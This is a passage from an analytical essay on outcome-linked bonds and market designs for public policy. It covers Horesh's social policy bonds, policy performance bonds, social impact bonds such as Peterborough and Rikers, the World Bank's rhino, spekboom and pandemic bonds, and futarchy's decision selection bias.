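Most governments already pay police forces and hospitals to pursue the goals the bonds would target. Horesh's *Transition to a Social Policy Bond regime* (2010) suggests cutting the budgets of health authorities and research institutes by 1 per cent a year in real terms and saving the money to redeem "Health Bonds". A health authority with a budget of £100 million would lose £1 million in the first year and £5 million in the fifth, which would free £15 million over the five years. Bondholders could then give extra money to the bodies they thought most effective, perhaps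 those in deprived areas where a little money achieves a lot.

Investors can allow for a gradual, announced cut when they bid, but an unexpected one can shift part of the city's budget onto bondholders. Suppose a company owns all £10 million of the crime bonds, and the city then closes a £500,000 youth scheme, which lowers the chance of success from 60 to 50 per cent. The company's bonds lose £1 million in value, so it will pay £500,000 to reopen the scheme. If the company refuses, the city saves the £500,000 and expects to pay £1 million less in redemptions, though its residents suffer more crime.

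Investors who foresee this will bid less. The terms could oblige the city to maintain its existing services, but a thirty-year promise to keep every service would protect the inefficient ones that Horesh wants bondholders to replace. A published schedule of cuts, with compensation if the city departs from it, looks like a better compromise. The organisations facing those cuts would presumably still oppose the bonds, like the OECD delegate who worried about everyone's jobs.

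### Climate Stability Bonds

All these difficulties grow when the issuer is a group of countries. In *Better than Kyoto* (2002), Horesh proposed Climate Stability Bonds as an alternative to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emissions limits for industrialised countries. He cited a model in which the treaty reduced warming in 2100 from 2.1°C to 1.9°C, so the world would reach the same temperature only six years later.

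A body under the United Nations or the World Bank would auction the bonds, which sell for £1 million each in Horesh's example. Each bond would be redeemable for perhaps £10 million once independent scientists certified that the climate had reached and sustained an agreed level of stability. Bondholders might plant forests to absorb carbon dioxide, help countries defend themselves against extreme weather, or try to make the Earth reflect more sunlight. Countries would contribute to the redemption fund in proportion to their national incomes.

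Every country would benefit from a stable climate whether or not it contributed, so each would have a reason to let the others pay. If a country that had pledged a fifth of a $10 trillion fund withdrew after twenty years, the rest would have to contribute another $2 trillion or the bonds would lose a fifth of their value. Putting the full sum in escrow at the start would prevent this, but governments seem very unlikely to agree to set aside so much for so long.

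Large emitters would also be in a similar position to Hanson's factory. Some of the most effective measures, such as a carbon tax, need legislation, which bondholders can't pass themselves. Horesh points out that governments could buy bonds and profit by passing climate laws. He also counts it as an advantage that bondholders could bribe corrupt governments to help. A government that expected a bribe might delay a law it would otherwise have passed.

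Horesh now emphasises more strongly the need to reduce the harm that the climate does to people, animals and plants. He would combine physical, biological, financial and social indicators, all of which would have to stay within approved ranges for a sustained period. Requiring all of them to do so makes the target harder to game, but it also makes payment less likely. If ten independent indicators each had a 90 per cent chance of staying within range, the chance of all ten doing so would be only about 35 per cent, and the bond issue would have to be larger to pay for the same work.

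In *I don't know* (2017), Horesh concedes that a carbon tax or tradeable permits might be more efficient than his bonds if greenhouse gas emissions are the established cause of climate change, as a better-informed correspondent had told him. He still thinks voters might more readily support paying for fewer climate disasters than for a change in the composition of the atmosphere, though the atmosphere is much easier to measure. His own test for using the bonds is that nobody should have much idea how to reach the goal, and climate change fails it because the cause is well established. The bonds might be more useful for adapting to extreme weather, where the best methods vary from place to place.

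### Making the government pay for failure

Michael Mainelli, who helped develop a rival design at the London think tank Z/Yen, starts from the worry that governments break their promises. *Policy Performance Bonds For ESG & Climate Change* (Mainelli, 2019) describes government bonds that pay more interest when the government misses a published target. Z/Yen presented the idea at a World Bank forum in 2009.

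*How Government Policy Performance Bonds Could Save The Planet* (Mainelli and Bouzidi, 2020) gives an example based on Britain's promise to reach net zero emissions by 2050. Cutting emissions in equal steps over thirty years would take them to 83.5 per cent of their starting level by 2025. If they hadn't fallen at all by then, the bond would pay 16.5 per cent interest that year. If they were at or below the target, it would pay no interest.

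| | Outcome bond | Policy performance bond |
|---|---|---|
| If the goal is met | The issuer pays the redemption value | The issuer repays the loan with little or no interest |
| If the goal is missed | The issuer pays nothing | The issuer repays the loan with extra interest |
| Who gains financially from success | Holders | The issuer |
| Who gains financially from failure | The issuer | Holders |

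The main buyers would be people who want insurance against a change of policy. A wind farm may lose money if a new government abandons climate targets, but an owner who held the bonds would then receive more interest. Mainelli considers a €1.5 billion tidal power scheme that depends on a high carbon price. If that price fell to €30 a tonne, the scheme would take 450 years to pay for itself, or 70 years with €150 million of bonds linked to the carbon price.

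Unlike Horesh's bonds, these give a government a direct reason to keep its word. A penalty on ordinary government debt may also be more credible than a single payment decades away, because a government that refused to pay it could find all its borrowing more expensive. But the bonds don't encourage outsiders to work towards the goal, and a holder without a wind farm would profit if the policy failed. The strength of the government's incentive also depends on how much debt it issues this way. On £1 billion of bonds, the penalty in the British example is £165 million, which ministers might well prefer to an unpopular fuel tax.

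A government could issue both bonds that pay if a goal is met and bonds that pay if it isn't. Suppose a city owes £10 million to one group of investors if crime halves by a given date, and £10 million to another group if it doesn't. The city pays the same amount either way, so it can't save money by changing the target or obstructing the work. The drawbacks are that the city pays even if crime doesn't halve, and that the second group would like crime to stay high.

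Mainelli reported in 2019 that no government had been brave enough to issue a policy performance bond. He thought the main obstacle was political, because the bonds would need stable policies across several parliaments, and he suggested that cities might try them first. Companies including the energy firm Enel have issued sustainability-linked bonds, which also tie interest to a target.

### Binding future voters

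Mainelli says one benefit of the bonds is that they would partly protect a politician's legacy from later elections. A voter who disliked that politician might see this as an attack on democracy.

The democratic case for long commitments starts with the interests of people who cannot vote. CUSP's *Democratic Reform, Intergenerational Justice and the Challenges of the Long-Term* argues that short-term politics leaves children and future generations with a changing climate, fewer species and greater inequality. Horesh's *Social Policy Bonds and direct democracy* proposes that the government list possible goals, such as less crime or cleaner air, with their rough costs, and that citizens rank them. Horesh expects this to make goals more stable and transparent, and people more aware of the trade-offs between them. To show that citizens can handle such questions, he cites Taiwan, where 447 people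 in 45 groups discussed how to deal with deepfakes and online scams.

Voters would certainly understand a goal like halving crime more easily than a police budget. The plan is weaker on rough costs, because a bond's price is a poor guide to what the work costs. A vote today also can show only what today's voters want. If a country issued thirty-year bonds on a high employment rate, most people might prefer, twenty years later, to retire earlier or spend more time with their children. Bondholders, the interest group that Shiller welcomed, would keep lobbying for high employment because they would have a large financial stake in it.

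Ordinary government debt also binds future voters, who have to repay it even if the spending achieved nothing. With an outcome bond, they pay only if the goal an earlier generation chose is met, which seems fairer as long as they still want it.

An exit clause could deal with much of the objection. The city might reserve the right to cancel its crime bonds at any time by paying holders 20 per cent more than the average market price over the previous year. If the bonds had averaged £6, ending the £10 million issue would cost £7.2 million. Future voters could change course at a known price, and active holders would be paid for the progress they had made. The clause would need a floor, perhaps the highest yearly average since the auction. Otherwise, a government could drive the price down with hostile announcements and buy the bonds back cheaply.

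## What have outcome-linked contracts and bonds shown in practice?

Governments have signed several hundred social impact bonds since 2010, and the World Bank has sold traded bonds whose payments depend on rhinos, carbon and epidemics. No crime bond exists, but these other bonds help to show whether investors can improve a result, whether they will risk losing their money, and whether a market price provides useful information.

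### Peterborough

The first social impact bond paid for the One Service, which supported men leaving Peterborough prison after sentences of less than a year. Caseworkers and volunteers met the men before their release and offered help for up to 12 months afterwards. Social Finance raised £5 million from trusts and foundations, according to Barrow Cadbury Trust's *Peterborough Social Impact Bond shown to cut reoffending and make investor returns*. The results covered every man released, whether or not he accepted help, so the service couldn't improve its figures by choosing easy clients.

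Under the terms described in the Ministry of Justice's *Social Impact Bond Payment by Results Pilot at HMP Peterborough*, investors would be paid if reconvictions fell by 7.5 per cent overall, or earlier if they fell by 10 per cent in a single group of about 1,000 men. Independent assessors measured the fall by comparing the men with others from different prisons who had similar ages, sentences and criminal records.

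The first group had 142 reconvictions per 100 men, 8.4 per cent fewer than the 155 in the comparison group, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Payment by Results pilots* (2014). The reduction was 9.7 per cent for the second group and 9.0 per cent for the two combined. Investors got their money back with a return of just over 3 per cent a year. A new national probation scheme would have covered the men in the planned third group, so the government paid the One Service an ordinary fee for that group instead of paying by results.

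The result is less certain than the payment suggests. Dorsett (2017), in *HMP Peterborough Social Impact Bond*, tested how much the result depended on who counted as a Peterborough prisoner. The assessors used the original definition for the first group, which included anyone who left Peterborough during the period. They used a revised definition for the second group, which included only men whose first release in the period was from Peterborough.

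| Estimate | Fall in reconvictions, first group | Fall in reconvictions, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Official result | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| Dorsett's test, original definition | 7.0% | 6.7% |
| Dorsett's test, revised definition | 7.4% | 12.7% |

Dorsett left out a few prisons, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with the official ones. The larger problem is that the margin of error for the first group ran from a fall of about 17 per cent to a rise of 3 per cent. An earlier review couldn't reproduce the official fall of 8.4 per cent and found one of 2.6 per cent. If payment had been based on that figure, the average fall across the two groups would have been about 6 per cent and the investors would have received nothing.

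The One Service probably did some good, but a single prison was too small a sample to measure how much. An outcome bond on a whole city's crime rate would have a larger sample, but no comparison group as good as the One Service's.

The evidence on new methods is also mixed. The research organisation RAND Europe judged the pilot a success but found that it hadn't necessarily fostered innovation, according to Civil Society's *Peterborough SIB did not foster innovation, evaluation finds*. But Tortorice and colleagues report in *A Theory of Social Impact Bonds* that the provider said the funding gave it more freedom to change its services in response to feedback. This is a modest version of the flexibility Horesh expects from bondholders.

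### Rikers Island

In 2012 New York City began a programme for 16- to 18-year-olds in its Rikers Island jail, using a group therapy meant to improve decision-making. Goldman Sachs agreed to lend $9.6 million for it. Parsons, Weiss and Wei (2016), in *Impact Evaluation of the Adolescent Behavioral Learning Experience (ABLE) Program*, explain that the city would repay the loan if the programme cut reoffending by 10 per cent, and would add a profit if the cut was 11 per cent or more. They measured reoffending by how many days in the year after their release young people spent back in the jail following a new arrest.

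The evaluators first tried to assign young people at random to housing units with and without the therapy. The jail moved about 40 per cent of them to other units for security and space reasons, so the two groups soon mixed. Instead, the evaluators compared the 2013 intake with similar teenagers who had entered the jail between 2006 and 2010, matching them on 34 characteristics. To allow for changes in policing and crime over those years, they also tracked 19-year-olds, who weren't eligible for the programme.

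Of the 1,691 teenagers who stayed at least a week in 2013, 87 per cent attended at least one therapy session. But the therapy made no measurable difference to reoffending, so the city owed nothing and the programme closed early.

Goldman had lent $7.2 million by then but lost only $1.2 million, because Bloomberg Philanthropies had guaranteed the other $6 million. Anderson and Phillips (2015), in *What We Learned From the Nation's First Social Impact Bond*, still call the contract a success, since taxpayers paid nothing for a programme that didn't work. They worked for Bloomberg Philanthropies and Goldman, so they had an interest in calling it a success, but they are right that taxpayers paid nothing. The city also got a careful evaluation, which many ordinary programmes never receive.

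The guarantee weakened Goldman's incentive to make the programme work. Under the original plan, Bloomberg would cover $7.2 million of the $9.6 million loan, so reaching the 10 per cent target was worth only $2.4 million more to Goldman than complete failure. Goldman's ability to help was also limited because it didn't directly control the programme, according to The Nation's *Goldman Sachs and Bloomberg Philanthropies’ Investment in Prison Reform Failed*. Two non-profit organisations ran the sessions, and a third managed the project.

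### When should investors make a difference?

*Social Impact Bonds* (Pauly and Swanson, 2014) first considers a programme whose chance of success is fixed and known to everyone. A charity whose government contract pays only for success could fund such a programme by selling ordinary risky bonds and defaulting on them if the programme failed. Donors could make up any shortfall in the return. A social impact bond would raise no more money and achieve no better results, so even a small extra legal cost would make it the worse choice.

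The answer changes if investors can raise the chance of success, perhaps by supervising the provider or suggesting better methods. Pauly and Swanson compare a donor who sits on the charity's board with an investor who shares the donor's values but also gets paid for success. When the burden of effort rises with its square, the investor's best level of effort is

effort = m × (b + v) ÷ 2

where m is how much each unit of effort raises the chance of success, b is the payment for success and v is what success is worth to the investor for its own sake. The donor's effort is only m × v ÷ 2. If a foundation values fewer reconvictions at £1 million and would also receive £3 million for them, it will therefore work four times as hard as an investor than as a donor.

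This works only if investors know something about the service. Pauly and Swanson point out that investors and managers may disagree, and that investors who are willing to help may lack the skill. Investors can also help by picking better programmes at the start. At Rikers, Goldman apparently had little chance to help with the service and didn't succeed in picking a better programme.

Tortorice and colleagues ask when a social impact bond would fund a programme that a government wouldn't borrow for. They find two such cases. One is when investors are more optimistic than the government. Suppose a programme costs £10 million now and would bring £14 million of benefits next year if it worked, and investors want an 8 per cent return. A government that thinks the programme has a 60 per cent chance of working expects £8.4 million of benefits, so it won't borrow £10 million and repay £10.8 million.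 Investors who think the chance is 80 per cent will fund the programme if the government promises them £13.5 million on success. The government expects to pay £8.1 million on average, which is less than the benefits it expects, so it agrees.

Society gains a programme it would otherwise have missed if the investors are right about the odds. But they will lose money on average, and may not invest again, if the government is right.

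The other case is when politicians particularly dislike paying for failures. They may reject a loan for a programme that both sides think has an 80 per cent chance of working, but accept a contract under which they pay nothing if the programme fails. Tortorice and colleagues leave the effect of investors' effort to later research, so their argument is about funding more programmes rather than making each one work better.

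Both arguments would apply to an outcome bond. Passive holders could take on risk that a government didn't want, but only active holders would raise the chance of reaching the goal.

### A small market with little published evidence

Brookings' *Global Impact Bonds Database Snapshot May 2025* (2025) counts 259 impact bonds in 40 countries, including 19 "development impact bonds", in which a donor rather than a government usually pays for the results. Together, the 259 bonds had raised about $524 million from investors, roughly an eighth of the $4 billion World Bank bond mentioned earlier. Contracts last a little over four years on average, and more than half serve 500 people or fewer.

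Other counts differ because researchers define the contracts differently. The Government Outcomes Lab's *INDIGO milestone 300 impact bonds and counting* (2024) reports that Oxford's dataset had already reached 300 impact bonds by November 2024. NORRAG's *Following the Money* (2026) lists 140 projects in education alone. They total $184 million of investment, 92 per cent of it in high-income countries. On any of these counts, social impact bonds remain a very small part of public spending.

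Some contracts have clearly succeeded. Tortorice and colleagues describe one in Rajasthan, India, for an organisation that helped girls enrol and learn in school. The organisation reached 160 per cent of its learning target, and investors earned 15 per cent. In Britain, The National Lottery Community Fund's *Commissioning Better Outcomes Independent Evaluation* (2025) concluded that such contracts can produce strong results and good value for money, but future ones need simpler, more flexible designs.

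It is much harder to show that outcome-linked contracts work better than ordinary funding. Emily Gustafsson-Wright, who runs the Brookings database, said no rigorous evidence proved that the benefits outweighed the costs, according to Banking Exchange's *Impact Bonds Capital Reaches $438.4m in October but Evidence Gap Remains*. A proper test would run the same service under an outcome-linked contract and an ordinary one. The Peterborough and Rikers evaluations compared people who were offered a service with people who weren't, so they tested the service, not how it was funded.

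Secrecy makes the comparison even harder. Tortorice and colleagues examined 131 contracts and found a published return on investment for only six. In *Seeking Outcomes Under Tight Budgets*, Shiva reviewed research on health contracts and found similar gaps in cost and performance figures. Shiva also reports that legal and administrative costs are high, and that few private investors take part because most think the returns are too low for the risk. One exception, an Australian health contract that protected investors' principal, attracted 50 investors and raised all the money it needed within a month.

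Critics also say the contracts have brought few new ideas. Roy, McHugh and Sinclair argue in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that almost all of them use well-established methods, because investors who want a return have little reason to back a risky experiment. Some providers told researchers that investors and intermediaries had left them with less flexibility than before, whereas the One Service reported having more.

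Horesh could reasonably reply that trading is meant to avoid this by letting someone with a better method buy the bonds. When the therapy at Rikers failed, New York could only end the contract. In *A successful Social Impact Bond* (2017), he calls social impact bonds a possible stepping stone towards his bonds, but thinks they are easier to manipulate because a known provider works towards a narrow target for a short time.

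### The rhino bond

In March 2022 the World Bank sold a five-year bond to protect black rhinos in two South African reserves, Addo Elephant National Park and the Great Fish River Nature Reserve. Investors paid 94.84 per cent of face value, or about $142 million, for the $150 million issue (World Bank, 2022). They receive no interest during the five years. Instead, the World Bank pays the reserves 152 million rand, or around $9 million according to Norad's *Rhino Bond*, for rangers, equipment and other conservation work.

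On 31 March 2027 the World Bank will repay investors the full $150 million, regardless of what happens to the rhino population. Investors will also receive a success payment that depends on how fast the population has grown. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects, will pay for the success payment. The company Conservation Alpha calculates the growth rate, and the Zoological Society of London checks it.

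| Yearly growth in rhino numbers | Success payment per $1,000 of bonds | Investor's total return per year |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or less | $0 | 1.1% |
| Up to 2% | $36.69 | 1.8% |
| Over 2%, up to 4% | $73.38 | 2.5% |
| Over 4% | $91.73 | 2.9% |

Investors are therefore giving up about $9 million of interest for a chance at a payment of up to $13.76 million. If the rhino population doesn't grow, they earn less than they would have from an ordinary bond but still make a small profit.

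The World Bank's *Wildlife Conservation Bond Operation (P174097)* (2026) reports that the rhino population grew by 7.83 per cent a year up to December 2025, compared with a fall of 3.7 per cent at the start. Annual growth of 7.83 per cent amounts to about 35 per cent over four years. The population could shrink by nearly 10 per cent in the final year and still average growth of more than 4 per cent a year over the five.

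The extra money may well have helped, since the parks now have almost three times as many rangers per square kilometre. But the bond has no comparison group, and the World Bank chose these parks partly because they seemed capable of succeeding. The 3.7 per cent fall before the bond may also have been unusually bad luck. If the rhinos would have recovered anyway, the Global Environment Facility will have paid $13.76 million for $9 million of conservation it could have funded directly. In return for the extra $4.76 million, it did not have to pay if the project failed.

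Investors had little reason to help the rhinos themselves. An investor who held a tenth of the bonds and raised the chance of the top payment from 50 to 70 per cent, with no payment otherwise, would gain about $275,000 on average. The gain would have been about $3.3 million if the $150 million of principal had also depended on the rhinos, so protecting the principal removed more than nine-tenths of the reward for helping. An investor would also have needed the parks' permission to do much.

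The bond is listed on the Luxembourg Stock Exchange, but neither the status report nor the World Bank's *Delivering Capital Markets Innovation to Create Jobs, Build Skills, and Conserve Biodiversity* (2026) mentions a market price. Even if the bond had traded often, its price would have revealed little about the rhinos. At the outset, a rise from 50 to 90 per cent in the chance of the top payment would have added less than 4 per cent to the price, while a one-point rise in interest rates would have lowered it by nearly 5 per cent. Comparing the bond with an ordinary World Bank bond would remove most of the interest-rate effect, but the rhino counts already show more directly how the project is going. The top payment now looks almost certain, so traders have very little left to forecast.

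### Spekboom

In April 2026 the World Bank sold a $120 million bond linked to planting spekboom, a South African shrub that absorbs a lot of carbon dioxide. The World Bank will repay the full principal in November 2040. Until then, investors receive fixed interest of 2.41 per cent a year and, from 2031, extra payments that depend on the carbon credits the plants generate. If the project goes as expected, the total return will be about 5.08 per cent a year, more than an ordinary World Bank bond would pay.

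Investors accept low fixed interest so that $25 million can go to a company called Imperative to restore 50,000 hectares of damaged land. Imperative receives the money in six instalments as it reaches agreed milestones. Any money it hasn't received by October 2030 goes back to the investors. Amazon has agreed to buy the project's carbon credits, so a company pays for the result instead of a government or a charity.

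| | Rhino bond | Spekboom bond |
|---|---|---|
| Money from investors | About $142 million | $120 million |
| Amount that goes to the project | About $9 million | $25 million |
| Project money as a share of investors' money | 6% | 21% |
| Time to maturity | 5 years | 14½ years |
| Who pays for success | An environmental fund | The buyer of the carbon credits |

A larger share of the Spekboom bond's value depends on the project, so news about the plants should affect its price more. Its long life also gives some support to Horesh's belief that investors will back distant goals if they can sell early. But its buyers know they will get their principal back in 2040, while buyers of an outcome bond on a thirty-year goal would have no such assurance.

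The Spekboom bond also fixes who restores the land. If another company found a cheaper way to do it, it couldn't take over from Imperative by buying up the bonds. Imperative gives up only a share of its carbon revenue, so it still has a good reason to make the plants grow, but the investors can do little to affect the result.

The World Bank has sold similar bonds linked to emissions in Vietnam and plastic waste in Ghana and Indonesia, and is preparing others for coral reefs and chimpanzees. GlobalCapital's *World Bank’s outcome bonds accelerate as investor interest grows* reports that each deal is complicated and slow to design, and that the protected principal is one of the main attractions for investors.

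### The pandemic bonds

Some investors will risk their principal if the interest is high enough. In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of three-year bonds to provide emergency money for poor countries in an epidemic. The riskier class, worth $95 million, paid more than 11 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, but its holders could lose all their principal if a serious outbreak met a list of conditions.

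The bonds paid out for a coronavirus only if the outbreak had lasted at least 12 weeks, killed enough people, caused at least 20 deaths in a second country and was still growing. These conditions made an unwarranted payout unlikely, but they also delayed payouts and made it easy for a serious outbreak not to qualify. An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people without releasing any of the bond money, because very few of the deaths were in other countries.

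Covid-19 met the conditions at the end of March 2020, almost three weeks after the World Health Organization called it a pandemic. Holders of the riskier class lost all their principal, and holders of the safer $225 million class lost a sixth of theirs. Together they lost $132.5 million.

The riskier class was rather like an outcome bond whose goal was to get through three years without a major epidemic. Its holders would have gained from preventing one, but the issue was too small for that gain to pay for much prevention, such as worldwide disease surveillance. Someone who owned the whole class and reduced the chance of a payout by five percentage points would have gained only $4.75 million.

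The bonds also provide rare evidence of how traders price a social disaster. Dealers cut their quotes for the riskier class steeply in February and March 2020, as the outbreak spread. But health officials could already see the published cases and deaths, and the price reflected the epidemic only indirectly, because it was a forecast of the payout, which depended on whether the outbreak would meet every condition before the bonds matured in July. A trader who expected a terrible pandemic might still have paid a good price if one of the conditions looked unlikely to be met.

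### Sustainability-linked bonds

Companies and governments have issued many more sustainability-linked bonds, usually with targets for their own greenhouse gas emissions. As with Mainelli's policy performance bonds, the issuer normally pays extra interest if it misses the target.

Some issuers have had to pay for missing their targets. Enel, for example, aimed to emit no more than 148 grams of greenhouse gases per kilowatt-hour of electricity in 2023. It emitted 160 grams, so it owed an extra quarter of a percentage point of interest on the bonds tied to that target. Thomä, in *Jakob Thomä… in defence of sustainability-linked bonds*, counts three missed targets and thinks there should have been a fourth. One research institute accused an issuer of using creative accounting to avoid a penalty.

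Thomä treats the failures as evidence that the targets aren't all easy. That is fair, but we can't infer much about the rest of the market from three failures. The Climate Bonds Initiative judged in 2023 that 85 per cent of these bonds didn't meet the standard of the Paris climate agreement, although Thomä replies that most of the problems were about methods and checking. Thomä also argues that if the bonds gave companies an easy benefit, more companies would issue them, and the bonds make up less than 1 per cent of the wider market for green and social bonds. But a company can get a similar label, with no risk of a penalty, by issuing a green bond, so the small share doesn't show that the targets are demanding.

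The penalties are usually small. Uruguay issued a $1.5 billion bond in 2022 with targets for emissions and native forests. The interest rate can rise by up to 0.3 percentage points if the country misses both targets, and can fall by the same amount if it does much better than promised. Uruguay could lose or gain at most $4.5 million a year, which is unlikely to decide its climate policy. Chile had issued the first such government bond earlier that year, but its interest rate could only rise. Uruguay's design is fairer to taxpayers because they also benefit from success.

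Small penalties also make the price a poor forecast. Suppose a company must pay an extra 0.25 percentage points of interest on a €1,000 bond for its last five years if it misses an emissions target. The penalty is worth at most €12.50. If the chance of a miss rose from 20 to 60 per cent, the bond would gain at most €5, or 0.5 per cent of its value. A fall of about 0.1 percentage points in market interest rates would have a similar effect, so officials would struggle to detect news about emissions in the price.

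### How close these come to an outcome bond

| Instrument | Could investors affect the result? | What could they lose? | What could a traded price reveal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social impact bond | Sometimes, by choosing or supervising the provider | Often everything, unless a charity or government guarantees it | Nothing, because investors normally can't trade it |
| Rhino bond | Hardly | Most of the interest | A little about rhino numbers |
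| Spekboom bond | Hardly | About half the expected interest | Somewhat more, over a longer period |
| Pandemic bonds, riskier class | Not at a cost that would pay | Everything | The chance of a payout |
| Sustainability-linked bond | Mostly no, because the issuer does the work | Usually nothing if the issuer succeeds, except the chance of extra interest | Very little, because penalties are small |

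Social impact bonds provide the best test of whether paying investors for results improves a service. So far, they suggest that it sometimes may, but they don't test trading. The rhino and Spekboom bonds test whether large investors will buy a security tied to a measured social result, and investors clearly will when the World Bank guarantees the principal. Holders of the pandemic bonds could trade them and could lose their principal, but the bonds paid them to bear a risk that they couldn't realistically reduce.

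The central claim of Horesh's proposal is that a new owner could buy a large stake, change the work and sell at a profit. None of these instruments has allowed that, so the claim remains untested. The failures at Rikers and the success with the rhinos are therefore only weak evidence for or against it.

The record is more discouraging about who would buy the bonds. Charities provided the money at Peterborough, a charity covered most of the loss at Rikers, and protected principal helped to sell both the Australian health contract and the World Bank's bonds. An issuer of outcome bonds could protect the principal too, but active holders would then have much less to gain from their work. To give them the same incentive as a £10 million crime bond, the city would have to promise £10 million for success on top of repaying the principal. The pandemic bonds suggest that the city could find buyers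 if it left the principal at risk, but only by offering a high return.

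## Would other market designs guide policy better?

Suppose the city is thinking of opening youth clubs in every district, and its crime bonds trade at £6. If we ignore interest and risk, this price means traders see a 60 per cent chance that crime will halve. But the mayor can't learn from it whether to open the clubs. Traders may be unsure whether the clubs will open and think they would raise the chance from 50 to 70 per cent. Or they may think the chance is 60 per cent with or without the clubs.

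Other designs get round this by asking traders what would happen with and without a particular policy.

### A forecast and a contract

In an article for the Hoover Institution, the economists Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock imagine an aid agency that wants more children in Malawi to receive a vaccine and values each extra vaccination at $5. An exchange first opens trading in two contracts. One pays $0.01 for every child vaccinated if the agency runs a programme, and its price of $1 implies that traders expect 100 vaccinations. The other pays $0.01 for every child vaccinated if there is no programme, and its price of $0.10 implies that they expect 10. The programme should therefore add 90 vaccinations, worth $450 to the agency.

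The agency uses the lower forecast to set the terms of a pay-for-performance contract. It offers $5 for each vaccination beyond the first ten and auctions the right to earn those payments. The agency expects to pay out $450, so a firm that expects to do the work for $150, including its profit, can bid up to $300. At that bid, the agency's expected net cost is $150. An outside auditor counts the vaccinations. Hahn and Tetlock (2005), in *Big Ideas*, add that the agency can set a minimum bid and cancel the project if nobody reaches it.

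Horesh uses the same subtraction to estimate costs from bond prices, but it works better here because the winning firm does all the work and the agency can see from the first contract how much the firm is likely to earn. The $150 still includes some allowance for risk.

Traders could also forecast the results of different payments. Suppose they expect 80 vaccinations if the agency pays $3 per child and 100 if it pays $5. If firms start with the children who are cheapest to vaccinate, the extra 20 cost firms between $3 and $5 each. With a competitive auction, the higher payment would therefore cost the agency $60 to $100 more.

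Hahn and Tetlock suggest that the winning firm could raise money and reduce its risk by selling some of the forecast contracts. If it sold 250 of them, it would owe their buyers $2.50 for each child vaccinated. It would then keep only half of the agency's $5, so it would no longer pay $4 to reach a child in a remote village. If it sold 500, it would gain nothing from vaccinating anyone. Buyers who foresaw this would pay less than $1.

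A mistake in the forecast of what would happen without the programme is a more serious problem. If 30 children would have received the vaccine anyway, the programme adds only 70 vaccinations, and its net benefit is $200. But the firm still bids $300, because the agency pays for each child from the eleventh onwards. The agency can't discover the mistake from the market, since the exchange cancels the second contract once the programme goes ahead.

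Hahn and Tetlock point out that prices in the Iowa political markets were closer to election results than polls were in 451 of 596 comparisons. This is good evidence that markets can forecast events, but weaker evidence that they can forecast the effect of a policy, because that effect is the difference between the outcomes with and without the policy, and only one of those ever happens.

### Letting forecasts choose the policy

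*Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) proposes a form of government that Hanson calls futarchy. Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and oversee its measurement. Speculators trade in conditional markets that forecast welfare with and without each proposed policy, and the government adopts a policy if forecast welfare is higher with it. Hanson says that the agencies that measure welfare should be independent of other institutions, and that courts could strike down some changes to the definition of welfare.

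Hanson's 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, show how to build such a market from ordinary contracts. For the youth clubs, an exchange could sell four of these contracts.

| The contract pays £1 if | Price |
|---|---|
| The clubs open and crime halves | 35p |
| The clubs open and crime doesn't halve | 15p |
| The clubs don't open and crime halves | 25p |
| The clubs don't open and crime doesn't halve | 25p |

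The first two prices add up to 50p, so traders see a 50 per cent chance that the clubs will open. Dividing 35p by 50p gives a 70 per cent chance of halving crime if the clubs open. The same calculation gives 50 per cent if they don't. The bond price of £6 showed only the overall chance of halving crime, which is 60 per cent. Under futarchy, with halving crime as the goal, the city would open the clubs.

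Hanson's blog post *Development Futures* suggests using these markets just for advice. If the Gates Foundation published its malaria projects and how it would judge them, anyone could set up a market on malaria rates with and without each project. The difference between the two forecasts would be the project's expected effect.

### When the gap is not an effect

A gap of 20 percentage points could appear even if the youth clubs had no effect on crime. Suppose good and bad economic times are equally likely, and crime has an 80 per cent chance of halving in good times and a 40 per cent chance in bad times, whether or not the clubs open. The city has more money in good times, so it has a 75 per cent chance of opening the clubs then and a 25 per cent chance in bad times.

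Crime has a 70 per cent chance of halving if the clubs open, because times are then probably good, and a 50 per cent chance if they don't, because times are probably bad. Prices of 70p and 50p would therefore be accurate forecasts, even though opening the clubs wouldn't reduce crime. Even if the clubs lowered the chance of halving crime by five points, the prices would be 65p and 50p, and the city would still open the clubs.

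*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* gives a model of this problem. When good and bad times are equally likely and the policy has the same effect in both, it reduces to

gap = effect of the policy + (2a − 1) × (G − B)

where a is the chance that the government adopts the policy in good times, 1 − a is the chance in bad times, and G and B are the chances of success in good and bad times without the policy. For the clubs, the second term is 0.5 × 40, or 20 points. The essay's own example is a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square, which a market might approve because only a rich country would build it. A market might also reject a useful bailout because governments pass bailouts when a crisis is coming.

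Hanson calls this decision selection bias. In the blog post *Decision Selection Bias*, he says it arises only when the decision depends on information that isn't in the prices. City officials could therefore trade on what they know about the economy, or publish it, and then decide at an announced time. Traders would know whether times were good, and both forecasts would be 80 per cent in good times and 40 per cent in bad times.

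The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) that letting the market decide doesn't remove the bias. Dynomight imagines a market that chooses between two coins. Coin A has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads. Coin B has a 59 per cent chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. The market flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 for heads, and refunds bets on the other coin. Coin A is slightly better, but traders will pay more for coin B if someone may discover which kind it is before the decision. If it turns out to be the tails kind, its price will collapse, the market will flip coin A instead, and they will get their money back.

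Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, set up this market and arranged to reveal the truth about coin B a day before trading closed. The price of coin B soon rose to about 90 per cent, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*.

The market could still choose correctly after the truth about coin B came out, so Dynomight proposed a version that is equally likely, each day, to close without warning or to reveal that truth. If the market closes first, coin B is flipped. If the truth comes out first, coin B is flipped only if it always lands heads. Overall, coin B is flipped 79.5 per cent of the time and is flipped and lands heads 59 per cent of the time. Its fair price before either event is therefore 59/79.5, or about 74 cents. At that price, a market that closed without warning would choose coin B even if coin A had a 70 per cent chance of heads.

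In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), Hanson accepts that these prices are misleading, but attributes this to new information arriving after traders set a price and before someone decides. A city that didn't know when it would decide could run a market just before each possible decision date, with "wait" as one of the options. This deals with the coin example, but requires enough trading on every date.

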